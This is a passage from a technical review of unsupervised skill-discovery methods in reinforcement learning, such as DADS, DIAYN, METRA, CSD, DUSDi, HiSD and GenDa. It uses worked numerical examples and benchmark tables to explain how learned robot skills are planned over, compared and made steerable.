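A plan in DADS is a short sequence of skill codes, each held for a fixed number of steps. The planner keeps a normal distribution over codes for each place in the sequence and improves these distributions as follows.

It begins by drawing a number of plans at random from the distributions. For each plan, it uses the skill dynamics model to predict the state after one step, feeds that prediction back into the model to predict the next step, and continues to the end of the plan. No robot moves during this process. The planner adds up the task reward along each predicted path to get the plan's return, R. It then sets the new mean of each distribution to a weighted average of the codes it drew, where plan k has the weight

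wₖ = exp(cRₖ) / Σ exp(cRⱼ)

The sum runs over all the plans, and c determines how strongly the average favours the best ones.

Suppose there are three plans, each with a single code that is a single number, and c is 1:

| Code | Predicted return | exp(return) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

The new mean is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.54, so the next round of plans will cluster around that value, closer to the code that did best. Sharma and colleagues set c to 10, which would give the first plan more than 99.99% of the weight in this example and move the mean almost all the way to 0.8.

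After several rounds, the robot executes only the first skill of the resulting plan. The planner then starts again from the robot's actual position. A wrong prediction about the distant future therefore does little harm, because the planner replaces that part of the plan before the robot reaches it.

The planning horizon depended on the reward. When the Ant's reward was its negative distance from the goal, the planner considered only one skill at a time, held for 10 steps, and refined 50 sampled plans over 10 rounds. In effect, it kept choosing the skill that would bring the robot closer soonest. When the reward was 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, each plan contained four skills of 25 steps each. Sharma and colleagues also smoothed these longer plans, so that each skill's code was 90% the previous code and 10% a new one. The planner therefore mostly chose a direction and made small corrections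 to it, which is a modest kind of composition.

The planner may also need predictions for cases that training didn't cover. Like DIAYN, DADS doesn't switch skills within a training episode, so the model learns what a skill does from states that the same skill produced. When the planner switches skills, the model has to predict from a state that a different skill produced. Sharma and colleagues mention that drawing a new skill partway through an episode could cover these cases, but note that it makes learning harder. This doesn't seem to have mattered much for the Ant, perhaps because its gaits leave it in similar postures.

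### How well the Ant followed directions

Sharma and colleagues first checked repeatability by running each skill several times and measuring how much the Ant's position varied between runs, relative to how far it had travelled. Runs of the same DADS skill stayed close together, while runs of the same DIAYN skill spread apart. DIAYN's discriminator also saw only the x and y coordinates, so extra input variables do not explain the difference. The DADS model also predicted the Ant's position well, with an error that grew more slowly than the distance travelled.

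The DADS skill code consisted of two numbers between −1 and 1, and the Ant's walking direction changed smoothly with the code. The planner depends on this smoothness because it averages good codes, which makes sense only if the codes between them are also good. With a list of 20 unrelated skills, that isn't guaranteed. Planning worked better with continuous codes than with 20 separate skills.

Sharma and colleagues next tested their planner on reaching goals up to 15 metres away along each axis. They compared it with a 2018 method that plans motor commands instead of skills, using a model of what each command does. They scored each run by the average distance to the goal over 200 steps, divided by the starting distance. Lower scores are better, and an Ant that stood still would score 1.

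The skill planner beat three versions of the older method, including one trained on the test goal itself. The comparison leaves out the experience DADS needed to learn its skills. This omission is reasonable if an operator will set many tasks, since they all share that experience, but it favours DADS if there is only one task.

#### Planner or learned controller

Sharma and colleagues then replaced the planner with a learned controller that chose a new skill every 10 steps. With DADS skills, the controller eventually steered the Ant to its goals about as well as the planner had. But it needed another 200,000 samples of experience for each goal, while the planner needed none. If a sample is one time step, that is 1,000 practice episodes per goal.

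With DIAYN skills, the controller failed to learn the task. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the wide spread of the DIAYN trajectories. If code 7 sometimes leads north and sometimes east, the controller can't learn when to use it, and each further skill adds uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of spread, because the two repertoires came from different objectives and probably differed in coverage as well as repeatability.

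More recent work also finds that a controller can't make up for a poor repertoire. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, controllers trained in the same way on skills from different methods performed very differently, and the one trained on skills from a method called LSD did poorly.

#### Distant goals

The last comparison was with goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains a single policy to reach whatever goal it is given as input. Here the input was the offset from the robot to the goal, and the training goals lay within 10 metres of the start along each axis. Sharma and colleagues then tested goals between 5 and 30 metres away.

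The planner and the goal-conditioned policy performed about equally well at distances the policy was trained on. At longer distances, the policy's performance dropped suddenly, while the planner's declined gradually. Some decline is unavoidable, because every run lasts 200 steps no matter how far away the goal is.

The difference makes sense given where each method uses the goal. A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as an input, and its training didn't include offsets of 25 metres. In DADS, only the planner receives the goal. The skill policy receives a code for walking in some direction, which on a flat plain is the same task 25 metres from the start as at the start. The advantage of DADS would probably be smaller in a building, where walking north has different results in different rooms.

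When the reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the goal-conditioned policy could not navigate at all. The planner did about as well as with the distance reward for goals up to roughly 20 metres away. If a goal is too far away for any simulated plan to reach, every plan has a return of zero, so a planner of this kind weights them all equally and cannot favour any direction.

### DIAYN's own results with a controller

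The failure of the DIAYN skills in these tests is surprising, because Eysenbach and colleagues had reported success with a learned controller the year before. In the first of their three experiments, a point moves around a square box. They chose 25 evenly spaced goals and trained a controller for each. The reward rose with the number of skills, which suggests that coverage limited performance. But the skills covered the box so well that the controller only had to pick one to complete the task, so this experiment did not test composition.

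The other two tasks were harder. A simulated two-legged runner had to get over hurdles 25 centimetres high and 3 metres apart. The Ant had to visit the corners of a square with 4-metre sides in a fixed order, scoring one point each time it came within half a metre of the correct corner, up to five points. In both tasks, the controller with DIAYN skills got more reward than three standard methods that learned without skills.

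The two Ant experiments differ in several ways that could account for the conflicting results:

| | Eysenbach and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Five waypoints, at most 4 metres apart | One goal, up to 15 metres away along each axis |
| Reward | One point per waypoint | Distance to the goal at every step |
| Time between choices | 100 steps | 10 steps |
| Comparison | Methods without skills | The same kind of controller with DADS skills |

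The most important difference is what DIAYN was compared with. A method without skills has to reach the first corner by chance before it receives any reward, so DIAYN could beat it with skills that were only roughly controllable. Eysenbach and colleagues also weakened the Ant's joints to make it more stable, which may have made its skills more regular. Sharma and colleagues' result calls for some caution because they tested DIAYN as a competitor to their own method, although they thank Eysenbach for helping to reproduce the baselines. Both results are probably correct. DIAYN skills are better than no skills when rewards are rare, but they are too imprecise for a controller to steer with over longer distances.

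When Eysenbach and colleagues let the discriminator see only the Ant's centre of mass, the controller collected more reward. As with DADS, the skills became easier to steer once a designer had specified what they should change.

### Rewards that a planner can calculate

DADS planning works without practice only if the test environment has the same physics as the training environment, with nothing changed except the reward. A simulator guarantees this and also provides the robot's exact position at every step. A real robot has to estimate its position, and its floor may be more slippery than it was during training.

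The planner must also be able to calculate the reward from what the model predicts. This is easy for distance to a goal or an instruction to keep out of part of the room, since both depend only on x and y. *COLLIE* scores its simulated Ant partly in this way, deducting 20 points for entering an unsafe area and giving 1 point for each step the Ant survives. But a planner whose model covers only x and y can't follow an instruction to keep the body level, because the model doesn't predict tilt. Training the model on every variable would allow such instructions but make the skills less repeatable, since the trajectories of the DADS skills spread out more when the model was not restricted to x and y.

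Many things people want from a robot are hard to express as a formula over positions and angles. A planner can instead work with true-or-false statements, such as "the door is open". In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), each skill comes with predictions of which statements will be true afterwards, and a standard planning program strings skills together to make the desired statements true. In one test, the door closed while the agent was lining up a block. The system detected that its plan no longer applied and made a new plan to open the door and then line up the block. However, the agent learned these skills from demonstrations. An intrinsic objective such as that of DADS doesn't produce statements about doors, so someone would have to supply them.

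### Tasks whose steps have a fixed order

Walking across an open plain is an easy test of composition, because almost any skill can follow any other and most mistakes only waste time. But in the video game Minecraft, a player has to collect wood before making a pickaxe and needs the pickaxe to mine stone, so a skill used at the wrong moment achieves nothing. Skills like those from DIAYN and DADS are poorly suited to this because they have no real initiation sets. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that most such methods lack them.

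In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) present HiSD, which finds skills in recordings of an already competent agent instead of using an intrinsic objective. It then identifies how those skills fit together. The recordings contain images but no actions, rewards or labels, although the user has to specify a maximum number of skills.

The Minecraft recordings came from VPT, a model OpenAI had already trained to play the game. The recordings for Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game in the same style, came from a search algorithm with hand-written hints. Harvey and colleagues simplified Craftax further by removing monsters and hunger and showing the agent the whole map.

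HiSD gives each image in a recording a skill label. It chooses the labels so that images with the same label look alike, and adds a penalty when images close together in time get different labels. This turns each recording into a short list of skills. HiSD then uses a compression algorithm called Sequitur to find repeated sequences of skills. Sequitur replaces any pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs twice with a new symbol, and removes any new symbol that is used only once.

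For example, two recordings might be "wood, bench, pickaxe, stone" and "wood, bench, pickaxe, wood". The pair "wood, bench" occurs twice, so the algorithm replaces it with A. Now "A, pickaxe" occurs twice, so the algorithm replaces it with B. Since A appears only inside B, the algorithm removes A and defines B as "wood, bench, pickaxe". The recordings shrink to "B, stone" and "B, wood", where B is a composite skill for making a pickaxe.

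Harvey and colleagues compared the labels with ones they had derived from the game's records, such as changes in the player's inventory. Their main measure for a skill is the number of images that both sets of labels assign to it, divided by the number that either set assigns to it. In Minecraft with 14 broad types of skill, HiSD scored 38%, while two earlier methods scored 14% and 6% even though they received action labels and the correct order of the skills. On the simplest Craftax task, the earlier methods scored 75% and 76%, and HiSD scored 63%.

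A single wrong label makes Sequitur treat two identical sequences as different. In a Craftax task where the agent always performed the same skills in the same order, the correct labels produced one hierarchy, but HiSD produced 36. In Minecraft, HiSD produced a different hierarchy for each of the 500 recordings.

#### Using the hierarchy for a new task

An agent needs to know which actions to take to carry out these skills, so Harvey and colleagues added the actions back to the recordings and trained a policy to imitate each skill. They also trained classifiers to recognise the states in which a skill can start (its initiation set) and those in which it should end. In Minecraft, the classifiers for endings were too unreliable to use, so skills ran on a timer.

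A learned controller then chose among the game's basic actions, the composite skills, and the skills that could start in the current state. In Craftax, it had to make a wooden pickaxe and received a single point for success. With the full hierarchy, the controller came close to the maximum score within about 30,000 steps. It did less well without the composite skills, and a controller with only basic actions never solved the task. In Minecraft, the HiSD controller succeeded in collecting a log 50% of the time, compared with 100% for controllers that used skills based on the correct labels.

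The hierarchy clearly made control easier, but the skills had an advantage over those learned without rewards. Every recording HiSD learned from showed an agent pursuing a goal, and making a wooden pickaxe was a step in the Craftax recordings. The skills were therefore almost certain to cover the new task. An agent trained only to behave in distinguishable ways might never have made a pickaxe.

Performance also depended erratically on how many recordings came with action labels. The table shows the average reward over ten training runs of the Craftax controller, where 1 is the maximum:

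| Recordings with action labels | HiSD hierarchy | Hierarchy from correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 250 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With fewer than 250 labelled recordings, individual runs tended either to solve the task or to fail completely. The hierarchy built from correct labels also collapsed in places, so Harvey and colleagues attribute the failures to the imitation of individual skills rather than to the way HiSD combined them. Composite skills make such errors worse because each part has to work before the next can begin. If three skills each succeed 90% of the time independently, a composite skill that runs all three succeeds about 73% of the time.

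## Which learned skills prove usable in benchmark comparisons

Benchmarks compare many skill-learning methods on the same simulated robots, but a high score doesn't always mean that an operator could steer the agent. It depends on what researchers measure after pretraining, the phase in which the agent learns without a task, and on what they still allow to change:

| Test after pretraining | What still learns | What a high score indicates |
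|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The policy's own weights | Pretraining speeds up later learning |
| Learned controller | Only the controller that sets the code | A controller can direct the skills after practising the task |
| Calculated code | Nothing | An operator can direct the skills straight away |
| State coverage | Nothing | The skills reach many different states |

In the second phase of the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which Laskin and colleagues released in 2021, the agent is fine-tuned on a task's reward. Fine-tuning can change any weight in the policy, so a skill for turning left may no longer exist by the end.

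Two years later, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, noted that the leading methods on URLB and similar benchmarks were those that only explore. Methods that learn distinguishable skills ranked behind them. Most of the leading methods have no skill code for an operator to set. URLB therefore measures how well pretraining prepares a network for more training, and we can't use its rankings to decide which repertoire is easiest to direct. (Skills that maximise mutual information may still be a good starting point for retraining, even though they are not optimal for every reward.)

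Some researchers then raised scores on the image-based version of the benchmark by giving exploring agents a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. Others tried to improve the skills themselves and tested them with the policy frozen. By comparing methods, they found several reasons why a diverse repertoire can be useless to a controller.

### Skills that barely move

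Mutual information depends on how easily an observer can tell skills apart, not on how far apart they are. Suppose one skill moves a robot 1 centimetre to the left and another moves it 1 centimetre to the right. If the observer can always tell which is which, the mutual information is ln 2 (about 0.69), and it is still ln 2 if the skills move the robot 10 metres instead. Any reversible transformation of the states, such as stretching or shrinking them, leaves the mutual information unchanged.

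An agent trained only to make its skills distinguishable can succeed with two clearly different twitches and never learn to walk. Some of the DIAYN and DADS experiments restrict the objective to the robot's position, which encourages walking, but the agent then won't learn skills that vary anything else.

#### Rewarding distance

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), a method from 2022, rewards skills for covering distance. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, describe how it works. A network φ turns each state into a list of numbers as long as the skill code z, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

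r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Suppose the code is (1, 0) and one step changes φ by (0.6, 0.2). The reward is 0.6, because only movement in the direction of the code counts. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the total change in φ along that direction, so moving back and forth earns no net reward.

On its own, this reward would be easy to inflate, since φ could turn a twitch into an enormous number. LSD therefore requires that

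‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

for any two states x and y, where ‖ ‖ means the ordinary straight-line length. φ can't change by more than the state does, so the agent has to cause large changes in the state to earn a large reward.

LSD's weakness is that it uses straight-line distance, which treats every variable alike. Measuring a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes each movement of that joint count 57 times as much, even though the robot moves the same way. The distance also doesn't distinguish between things that are easy to move and things that are hard to move. In the FetchPush simulation, where a robot arm can push an object around a table, LSD and DIAYN both learned to move the gripper to different places but not to push the object, because moving the gripper was enough to satisfy their objectives. A controller limited to these skills can't push the object anywhere, however well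 it chooses among them.

#### Rewarding changes that are hard to make

Controllability-Aware Skill Discovery (CSD), by Park and colleagues, keeps the reward from LSD but replaces the straight-line distance with one that is larger for changes the current skills rarely produce. A second network predicts a normal distribution over the next state. The distance is the squared difference between the actual next state and the predicted mean, measured relative to the predicted spread.

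Suppose the network predicts that the gripper and the object will, on average, stay where they are, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres for the gripper and 0.1 centimetres for the object. A 1-centimetre movement then adds (1/5)², or 0.04, to the squared distance if the gripper makes it, and (1/0.1)², or 100, if the object does. The agent can therefore get a far larger reward by moving the object. As it learns to do this more often, the predicted spread grows and the distance shrinks, so training shifts towards whatever is still difficult.

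In FetchPush, CSD learned skills that moved the object along many different paths. Park and colleagues believe it was the first method to learn varied object manipulation in this environment without a person telling it to focus on the object. This added coverage is useful to a user, but a movement's difficulty is only a rough guide to its usefulness, since a movement may be rare because nobody would want it.

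#### Measuring distance in time steps

Straight-line distance and the skills based on it work poorly when the agent sees only camera images. A change in light can alter thousands of pixels, while a robot walking several metres may change only a few. METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction) therefore measures the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other.

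Formally, METRA replaces mutual information with a quantity called the Wasserstein dependency measure. Both compare how states and codes actually occur together with how they would occur if they were unrelated. Mutual information depends on how distinguishable these two distributions are, whereas the Wasserstein measure depends on how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. After some simplification, Park and colleagues arrive at the following objective:

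maximise E[Σ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z], with ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart

The sum runs over the steps of an episode. If φ can change by at most 1 per step, two states k steps apart differ by at most k in φ.

This explains why METRA doesn't just learn to stand still in different poses. Suppose a robot can switch between any two standing poses within 10 steps, and the code has length 1. φ can place the poses at most 10 units apart, so a skill that moves to a new pose and stays there gets a reward of at most 10. A skill that walks in a straight line for 200 steps can get up to 200.

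A code with two numbers can represent only two directions, and the objective favours those in which the robot can travel for longest. Under simplifying assumptions, Park and colleagues prove that a version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. On the simulated Ant, and on a humanoid that saw only images, the two numbers in φ came to represent the robot's x and y coordinates, which Sharma and colleagues had chosen by hand for DADS. The designers still helped the image-based robots by colouring the floor so that a robot could work out where it was.

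φ also gives the operator a way to select a skill. To get from state s to goal g, the code is

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

If φ(s) is (2, 1) and φ(g) is (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4) and its length is 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the code (0.6, 0.8), without training a controller.

Park and colleagues tested METRA on five simulated robots, three of which received only 64-by-64-pixel images as input. Of the 12 methods they compared, only METRA learned varied ways of moving around on the image-based humanoid and four-legged robot. The methods that only explore mostly produced chaotic movement. They failed to cover the available space even on the Ant, where they received exact joint angles, presumably because there are always new combinations of joint angles to try.

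The tests with frozen skills are more relevant to steering. When a learned controller chose among the skills, METRA had the best or nearly the best score on all five tasks. When the operator calculated the code from a goal, METRA scored higher than DIAYN, LSD and LEXA on all five goal-reaching tasks. LEXA trains one policy to reach any goal.

METRA may give little reward for some changes that are hard to undo, even if they would matter a great deal to a user. Knocking a cup off a table might take 5 steps, while putting it back might take 500. Because distances in φ are the same in both directions, φ can place the two states at most 5 units apart.

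### Whether METRA still maximises mutual information

Park and colleagues presented METRA as an alternative to mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information theory can explain most of METRA's success.

METRA's training procedure enforces its distance limit only on average, because it uses one penalty weight for all pairs of states. After long training on the Ant, the average squared change in φ per step was 0.99, close to the limit of 1, but some individual steps exceeded the limit and others fell below it. φ therefore isn't a strict measure of the number of steps between two states.

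They then show that the way METRA trains φ approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and a pair of consecutive states:

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[u · z] − E[log E(exp(u · z′))]

Here u is the change in φ in one step, z is the code in use, and z′ is a random code. The first term is large when u matches z, and the second lowers the total when u also matches other codes.

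However, METRA's policy receives only the first term as its reward. To see why this matters, suppose the code is either 1 or −1 with equal probability and the agent moves in the direction of its code:

| Change in φ in one step | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.69 |

With both terms, the reward levels off at ln 2 once the two skills are easy to tell apart, whereas with only the first term, moving further always increases the reward.

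Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method called contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ directly on the bound and rewards the policy with only the first term. On six simulated robots, CSF performed about as well as METRA in coverage, reaching goals with a calculated code, and tasks with a learned controller. When they added the second term to the policy's reward, CSF failed to learn useful skills on the Ant.

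Zheng and colleagues take their results as evidence that mutual information is still a good basis for learning skills. This seems right for training φ, but their experiment also supports the criticism that led to METRA, because a policy that maximised only mutual information did badly, while the version that worked also had an incentive to keep moving. The two papers differ more over how to describe this incentive than over whether an agent needs it.

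### Codes that change several things at once

Skills can cover a wide range of behavior and still be awkward to use. In *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that drives a car. If changing the skill code alters the speed, steering and headlights together, a controller can turn on the lights alone only by finding another code that keeps the speed and direction the same. They call such skills entangled.

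Their method, DUSDi, divides the state into N parts, called factors, and gives the code one component for each. In the car, one component would control speed, another steering and a third the headlights. If each component has 5 possible values, there are 5³, or 125, codes. With an unstructured list of 125 skills, the controller might have to try many to find one that changes only the headlights. With separate components, it can keep the first two fixed and try the 5 values of the third.

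Training maximises

Σ [I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ I(S⁻ⁱ; Zⁱ)]

where Sⁱ is factor i, Zⁱ is its component of the code, and S⁻ⁱ stands for all the other factors. The first term rewards a component for controlling its own factor, and the second penalises it for affecting the rest. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. They keep it below 1 because some side effects are unavoidable. A robot that needs a tool to move an object must also move the tool, and a large penalty could teach it to leave both alone.

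As in DIAYN, discriminators estimate these quantities. If a component has four equally likely values and a discriminator assigns 90% probability to the correct one based on the component's own factor, the component adds 1.28 to the reward, as a DIAYN skill would. If the correct value can also be predicted from the other factors with 90% probability, the penalty is a tenth of that, 0.13. The agent therefore gains more from controlling the right factor than from avoiding side effects, but it still has a reason to avoid them where it can.

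DUSDi's penalty doesn't guarantee small side effects, because a discriminator gives only a lower bound on mutual information, and the true value may be higher than the estimate. Raising that bound does ensure that a component controls its factor. But because DUSDi builds on DIAYN's reward, a component could still satisfy the objective with a tiny change to its factor.

Hu and colleagues tested DUSDi in four settings, including a walking robot, a group of agents that must act at the same time, and a realistic robot simulation. They froze the skills and trained a controller to choose all the components of the skill code at regular intervals. DUSDi's skills led to significantly better results on complex tasks than skills from earlier methods did. Since the policy's weights stayed fixed, this is evidence that the structure of the code makes an agent easier to direct.

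Separate components also help when a task has several rewards, such as one for speed and one for lighting, because the controller can adjust each component using only the reward it affects. A designer can also restrict a component so that its factor takes only certain values, which is a limited form of exclusion. Both uses depend on dividing the state into sensible factors. This is easy when a simulator lists every object separately, but an agent that sees images needs another network to pick out the objects first.

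### Fast exploration or precise movement

Even with a well-organised code, designers must choose how many features of the robot's movement it controls. If the code sets only how far the robot moves forward, a controller can explore quickly but can't place a foot on a particular step. Also setting height, tilt and the position of each foot allows that precision, but gives the controller far more options to search. With 10 possible values for each feature, one feature gives 10 options and five give 100,000.

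*Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) examines this trade-off with a simulated two-legged robot called Walker. The robot practises reaching target values for five features: forward position, height, body tilt, and the position of each foot. It practises every combination of these features, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 kinds of skill. Its reward at each step is the reduction in the distance to its target. The training involves no task, but people chose the features.

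After pretraining, a method called HSD-3 freezes the skill policy and adds two levels of control above it. The top level chooses which features to control, and the next level chooses their target values. In most tasks, both choose again every 5 steps. On a staircase, the controller mostly set the body's position on the way up, switched to a different pattern for running along the top, and directed the right foot on the way down to keep the robot balanced.

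The table shows average scores over nine runs, after 7.5 million steps of training on each task. In every task except balancing a pole, the robot earns points for getting past obstacles or steps, or for shooting a goal:

| Task | No skills | DIAYN | All five features | Best fixed set | HSD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump over hurdles | 2.2 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Duck under bars | −0.1 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
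| Climb and descend stairs | 5.0 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Cross gaps | 0.1 | 3.4 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| Kick a ball at a goal | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Balance a pole | 867 | 840 | 790 | 868 | 876 |

The "best fixed set" is the set of features that worked best for that task, which the researchers could identify only by trying all 31. No set was best for every task. Controlling the position and tilt of the body worked well for most tasks, but kicking the ball required control of the feet. HSD-3 came close to the best fixed set or beat it without anyone having to know the right features in advance. (The results for gaps varied widely between runs, so the differences between the last three columns mean little there.)

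DIAYN received the same five features but scored much lower on most tasks, so choosing good features isn't enough if the skills are imprecise. Pole balancing, which gives a reward at every step, is an exception, since an agent without any pretrained skills did almost as well as HSD-3. Frozen skills seem to help most when a controller would otherwise rarely receive a reward.

With a more complex humanoid robot, HSD-3 made little progress on the gaps or kicking tasks. It also needed millions of practice steps for each task, so an operator couldn't have used it to give the robot a new instruction and have it followed immediately.

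### Skills that stop working in a new place

Most of these comparisons start the robot in the same place for pretraining and the later task. Park, Oh and colleagues changed the starting position in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (July 2026) and found that METRA's skills no longer worked reliably. The same skill code sent a humanoid along different paths depending on where it started.

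This happens because METRA's policy receives the robot's position on the ground as input. If every training episode starts at the origin, the policy can learn to link a code to particular coordinates, although walking forward shouldn't depend on them. DADS had avoided this by withholding the position from the policy, but this again required a designer to know what to withhold.

Park and colleagues' method, GenDa, learns what to leave out. An encoder turns the state s into a summary ℓ, and the policy sees ℓ instead of s. The encoder maximises

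I(ℓ; s) − I(ℓ; φ(s))

so the summary keeps information about the state but drops whatever φ already captures. Since φ mostly captures where the robot is, the summary mostly describes its posture.

To test this, they froze the skills and trained a controller to reach goals, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the "random start" task, the controller practised from varied starting points as well as being tested on them. The table shows average success rates over four runs for robots with exact measurements of their state:

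| Robot | Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Fixed start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid | Random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid | Easy maze | 34% | 19% | 78% |
| Humanoid | Hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Four-legged robot | Fixed start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Four-legged robot | Random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Four-legged robot | Easy maze | 14% | 2% | 33% |
| Four-legged robot | Hard maze | 0% | 0% | 13% |

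METRA matched GenDa on the four-legged robot when the start was the same as in pretraining. Its drop from 52% to 4% on the humanoid shows that results from a single starting point can be misleading. In principle, a controller could learn what each code does in each place, but 20,000 practice steps were evidently not enough. GenDa without the encoder reached many states during pretraining yet struggled with random starts, so high coverage did not ensure that a controller could use the skills.

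The encoder helped less when the surroundings looked different. With image-based skills on the four-legged robot, GenDa kept 81% of its original coverage when the background changed to a new solid colour, and 62% when it changed to a gradient. Without the encoder, it kept 41% and 23%.

#### Old experience with outdated codes

GenDa is also meant to make pretraining more efficient. Methods such as METRA reuse saved experience, but φ keeps changing, so the code stored with an old episode may no longer describe what happened in it. Suppose the robot walked with the code (1, 0), and the current φ places the end of that walk at (12, 5) relative to its start. GenDa replaces the old code with the direction of that displacement, (0.92, 0.38).

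If φ mapped every episode to the same direction, all the new codes would match perfectly and the repertoire would disappear. To prevent this, GenDa adds a penalty when the new codes in a batch point in similar directions.

Relabelling experience lets the agent train more often on the same data without becoming unstable. Pretraining for 2 million steps instead of 10 million was enough for simple navigation. GenDa's humanoid reached 73% of goals from a fixed start and 77% from random starts, still well above METRA and CSF. But its success in the hard maze fell from 41% to 14%, so longer routes still benefited from more pretraining.

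Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to handling objects. It inherits METRA's reward for moving far, which discourages the small, careful movements a gripper needs. They suggest adding a magnitude to the skill code, so that a controller could select small movements as well as large ones.

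## The 2020 real-robot test of learned gaits for navigation

In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) had a small four-legged robot learn to walk on a real floor with a new version of DADS, then steered it towards a goal with the planner from the 2019 Ant experiments. They did this without the advantages of a simulator, which can put a fallen robot back on its feet instantly, give its exact position and run for weeks without wearing out a motor. Such tests were rare, and four years later Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Constrained Skill Discovery* that few skill-discovery methods had yet reached real robots.

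### Learning from old experience

The original DADS learns too slowly for a physical robot. On one variant of the simulated Ant, it needed 16 million steps to reach a reward that the new version of DADS reached in about a quarter as many. The real robot took 10 steps per second, so 16 million steps would take more than 18 days of continuous walking.

DADS needs this much experience because its training is on-policy. It discards each batch of steps after learning from it, since the steps no longer describe the agent accurately once the policy changes. The 2020 version, off-DADS, is off-policy. It stores recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples of them, so it can use each step many times.

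The policy can learn from old steps fairly easily because its training algorithm, soft actor-critic, can estimate how good an action is from any record of what followed it, whichever policy chose the action. But DADS calculates its own reward, and the reward stored with an old step soon becomes outdated. In the earlier example, a step to the left had a reward of 2.48 because its probability was 0.6 under the skill in use and 0.05 on average under random codes. If many other codes now also produce steps to the left and the average has risen to 0.3, the reward for the same step is only ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. Off-DADS therefore recalculates the reward with the latest skill dynamics model whenever it uses an old step.

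The skill dynamics model has a similar problem, because it must predict where each code leads now. If a code made the robot walk left an hour ago and makes it walk right today, a model that learned equally from both records would be wrong about the current skill. Off-DADS gives each recorded step a weight:

w = π(a | s, z) / π_c(a | s, z)

Here π is the current policy and π_c is the older copy that took the action. Actions that the current policy would still choose count for more, and actions that it has abandoned count for less. Off-DADS also clips the weights to between 1/α and α, so that no single step dominates. With α = 10, the results look like this:

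| Probability under the old policy | Probability under the current policy | Ratio | Weight after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

These weights are biased, partly because they are clipped and partly because they correct for how likely the action was but not for how likely the robot was to be in that state. A full correction would also multiply the ratios for every earlier step in the episode, and the product can become very small or very large. If each ratio were 0.9, the product after 100 steps would be about 0.00003, and if each were 1.1, it would be about 14,000. Sharma and colleagues accepted some bias in exchange for stable training. A short buffer limits the bias because its steps come from recent policies, which resemble the current one.

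### How much experience off-DADS saved

Sharma and colleagues compared four versions of off-DADS with the original on a simulated two-legged runner, the Ant and a humanoid. The four versions combined a buffer of 10,000 or 1 million steps with an α of 1 or 10, where 1 turns the weighting off. They trained each version five times.

All four versions needed less experience to learn than DADS did. The largest gain, about fourfold, came on the Ant when the skill dynamics model was given only the Ant's x and y coordinates. Setting α to 10 worked at least as well as setting it to 1 on every robot, so the weighting seems worthwhile despite its bias.

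The fourfold gain may simply come from more frequent updates. On this version of the Ant, off-DADS updated its networks after every 500 new steps, while DADS did so after every 2,000. The saving in steps is still real, because reusing old steps makes such frequent updates practical. But these comparisons measured only the intrinsic reward, not how easy the finished skills were to steer.

### The robot and its enclosure

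The robot, D'Kitty, has 12 motorised joints, costs about $4,200 and takes six hours to build. Ahn, Zhu and colleagues designed it to withstand long periods of trial and error, which can wreck more expensive machines (*ROBEL*, 2019).

Two D'Kittys shared a walled area of 4 by 4 metres. Five cameras along two of the walls tracked eight LED markers on top of each robot to measure the position and orientation of its body 480 times per second. Three cables connected each robot to power and the computer, and an overhead support kept them from tangling. Each robot ran a recent copy of the policy while a central program gathered the results and trained the networks.

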